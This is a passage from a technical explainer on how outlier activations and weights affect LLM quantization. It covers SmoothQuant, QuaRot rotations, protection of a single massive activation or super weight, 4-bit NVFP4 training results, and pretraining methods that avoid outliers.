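The setting α controls how much of the scale moves from the activations to the weights. At α = 0.5, a channel with activations up to 60 and weights up to 0.5 gets a factor of about 11. The largest activation shrinks and the largest weight grows, both to about 5.5, so their product is still 30. The rounding step for the activations falls from 0.47 to 0.043. The weights become harder to round, but 8 bits still give them more than enough precision.

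The model computes the same function with a value of 5.5 in that channel as with 60, so the next layer depends on the product of the value and the weights, not on the large value itself. However, the scaling usually acts just after normalisation, so the outliers in the residual stream remain.

BLOOM-176B needs much less help than OPT-175B, since plain rounding cost it only 4 percentage points on the four tests used for OPT-66B.

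### Rotation

With 4 bits, the weights no longer have much precision to spare, and SmoothQuant fails. *QuaRot* instead rotates the whole residual stream, which leaves the model's predictions unchanged. It uses a Hadamard matrix, whose entries all have the same size and differ only in sign. With four channels, each new value is half the sum of the old ones, with plus and minus signs that differ from row to row:

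| | Channel 0 | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before | 60 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| after | 30.15 | 29.55 | 30.25 | 30.05 |

The rotation preserves the vector's length, and the reverse rotation recovers the original numbers exactly. With 4,096 channels, the outlier contributes only 60 / 64, or 0.94, to each coordinate. If the other values have a root mean square of 0.25, few coordinates will exceed 2, and the 8-bit step falls from 0.47 to about 0.016.

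Ashkboos and colleagues build the rotation of the residual stream into the weights in advance, so it adds no computation at run time. They can't do the same for the feed-forward neurons, because SiLU acts on each neuron separately. Instead, the model rotates the neuron values at run time, just before the down-projection, and a matching change to the down-projection weights undoes the rotation.

| 4-bit method | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
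|---|---|---|
| none (16 bits) | 5.47 | 4.88 |
| SmoothQuant | 83.12 | 35.88 |
| QUIK, 256 outlier channels in higher precision | 8.87 | 7.78 |
| *QuaRot* | 6.10 | 5.40 |

The comparison with SmoothQuant is somewhat unfair, because *QuaRot*'s figures also rely on GPTQ, a method that rounds weights so that their errors partly cancel. With simple weight rounding, as in the SmoothQuant row, *QuaRot* reaches a perplexity of 8.37 on Llama-2-7B, still about a tenth of SmoothQuant's. Rotation also beats QUIK, which uses GPTQ too and keeps 256 channels in higher precision.

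Before rounding, the rotated Llama-2-7B makes the same predictions as the original, even though no channel in its stream stands out. The model therefore does not need a large value in any single coordinate. But the rotated vector has as large a component along the outlier's direction as before, and removing that direction would do the same damage as deleting the original channel.

Deleting one coordinate of the rotated model, by contrast, would remove only about 1/4,096 of the outlier. A few directions still dominate after rotation, but they no longer align with single channels as they did in the model that training produced. This fits the evidence that the optimiser and the separate normalisation weights cause that alignment.

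Rounding to 4 bits still does harm after rotation. In the 4,096-channel example, the rounding step is still about 0.29, larger than a typical ordinary value. *OffQ* (2026) reports that activations keep a large variance even after the best rotations, and that running a model entirely in 4 bits remains unreliable.

*OffQ* chooses a rotation that turns the outlier into a shared offset within each group of values. The rotation in the four-channel example above happens to do this. All four rotated values lie between 29.55 and 30.25, so an asymmetric 4-bit grid needs to cover a range of only 0.7, in steps of about 0.05.

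### Protecting one activation or one weight

Yu and colleagues tested how much of the rounding damage comes from a single massive activation. They replaced it with the median value, rounded everything to 8 bits, and then restored the original value in 16 bits. Without the last step, the activation would be deleted, which can wreck a model.

In Llama-7B, the procedure removed 0.09 of the 0.15 increase in perplexity, while SmoothQuant, which rescales every channel, removed 0.12. In OLMo-7B, plain rounding raised perplexity from 7.51 to 8.70, and protecting one activation lowered it to 7.80. In Mistral-7B, the benefit was only 0.01, perhaps because the model's normalisation weights already shrink the massive activation.

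Yu and colleagues used a separate rounding step for each token, so protecting one activation could directly improve the rounding of only one token's values. The gain therefore suggests that the small values at a spike token matter to some extent, even though that token's vector is nearly constant after normalisation. But plain rounding did little harm to Llama-7B, and the method has not been tested on a model like OPT-175B, where whole channels are large at every token.

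Weights need a different treatment. Clipping the largest weights to a lower maximum before rounding is a common way to get finer steps, but it damages the outlier. Yu and colleagues clipped the large weights, rounded them all to 4 bits, and then restored only the super weight. As larger groups of weights shared a step, accuracy fell less with this method than with plain rounding. They also found that AWQ, an established method for rounding weights, multiplies Llama-7B's super weight by 12 before rounding, although its developers did not design it around super weights.

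### Training in 8 and 4 bits

All the remedies above apply to models that are already trained. Training with few bits is harder, because rounding errors also affect the gradients and can build up over a long run. According to *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), an NVIDIA research report, 8-bit training is now widespread, and current work focuses on 4 bits.

NVFP4, NVIDIA's 4-bit format, limits the damage from outliers by giving every 16 values their own scale. It can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with either sign, multiplied by that scale. If a group's largest value is 60, the scale is 10, and any value below 2.5 in magnitude becomes 0. An outlier can therefore make up to 15 other values round to 0, rather than the thousands it could affect if they all shared one scale.

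NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model in this format on 10 trillion tokens, with Hadamard rotations in part of the gradient calculation. It scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, compared with 62.62% for the same model trained in 8 bits. Its loss was less than 1% above the 8-bit model's for most of the run and slightly over 1.5% above it at the end. Removing the rotations increased the loss.

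Training failed when every linear layer used 4 bits, and the failure came from the last few layers. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this with a recipe that rounds more accurately and uses more rotations. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with it still diverged after 300 billion tokens when all layers used 4 bits. With the last 15% of the network in 16 bits, the model's final loss after a trillion tokens was within 1.2% of a fully 16-bit run, and that of a 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts was within 0.81%. Better handling of outliers is evidently not enough for the last layers. This may be because large values tend to accumulate there, but neither paper establishes the cause.

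*Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* tracked individual channels during training. Early on, the large values moved from channel to channel, but later they settled in a few fixed ones. The researchers therefore identified these "hot channels" periodically and added back what rounding had removed from them. This correction, together with higher precision for some sensitive operations, cut the gap in loss from 0.94% to 0.58% in a 1.3-billion-parameter model.

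That run lasted only 60 billion tokens. Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of 4-bit recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion, and that weaker recipes often looked better at first.

The largest published example is NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a model with 550 billion parameters that trained on 20 trillion tokens, mostly in 4 bits. To estimate how much rounding raised the loss, NVIDIA switched copies of the model to 16 bits at three points and continued training them. The 4-bit model's loss was less than 0.4% higher than theirs on average. This probably understates the full effect of rounding, because the copies had already trained on trillions of tokens in 4 bits.

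The run became unstable twice. NVIDIA traced the first failure to reduced precision when adding up gradients for the output layer. The second came at about 16 trillion tokens, and switching to 16 bits did not prevent it. The residual vectors in the early layers had begun to show large spikes in length several trillion tokens earlier, but NVIDIA could not establish whether the spikes caused the failure.

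### Models built to have few outliers

The alternative is to prevent outliers from forming. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) combined three changes to training: the Muon optimiser, a single normalisation weight for the whole vector, and a learned matrix that spreads out large values from the embeddings. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, using about 2% more computation than usual.

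| Training | Excess kurtosis | Average on ten tests after 4-bit rounding |
|---|---|---|
| standard, with Adam | 1,818.56 | 26.5 |
| Park and colleagues | 0.04 | 35.7 |

Excess kurtosis is kurtosis minus 3, so a value near zero means no channel stands out. The model is a much longer test of Muon than the small experiments with other optimisers, although the combined result can't show how much each change contributed. It also supports the explanation that outliers cause rounding damage, since it never formed outliers and lost less of its ability in 4 bits.
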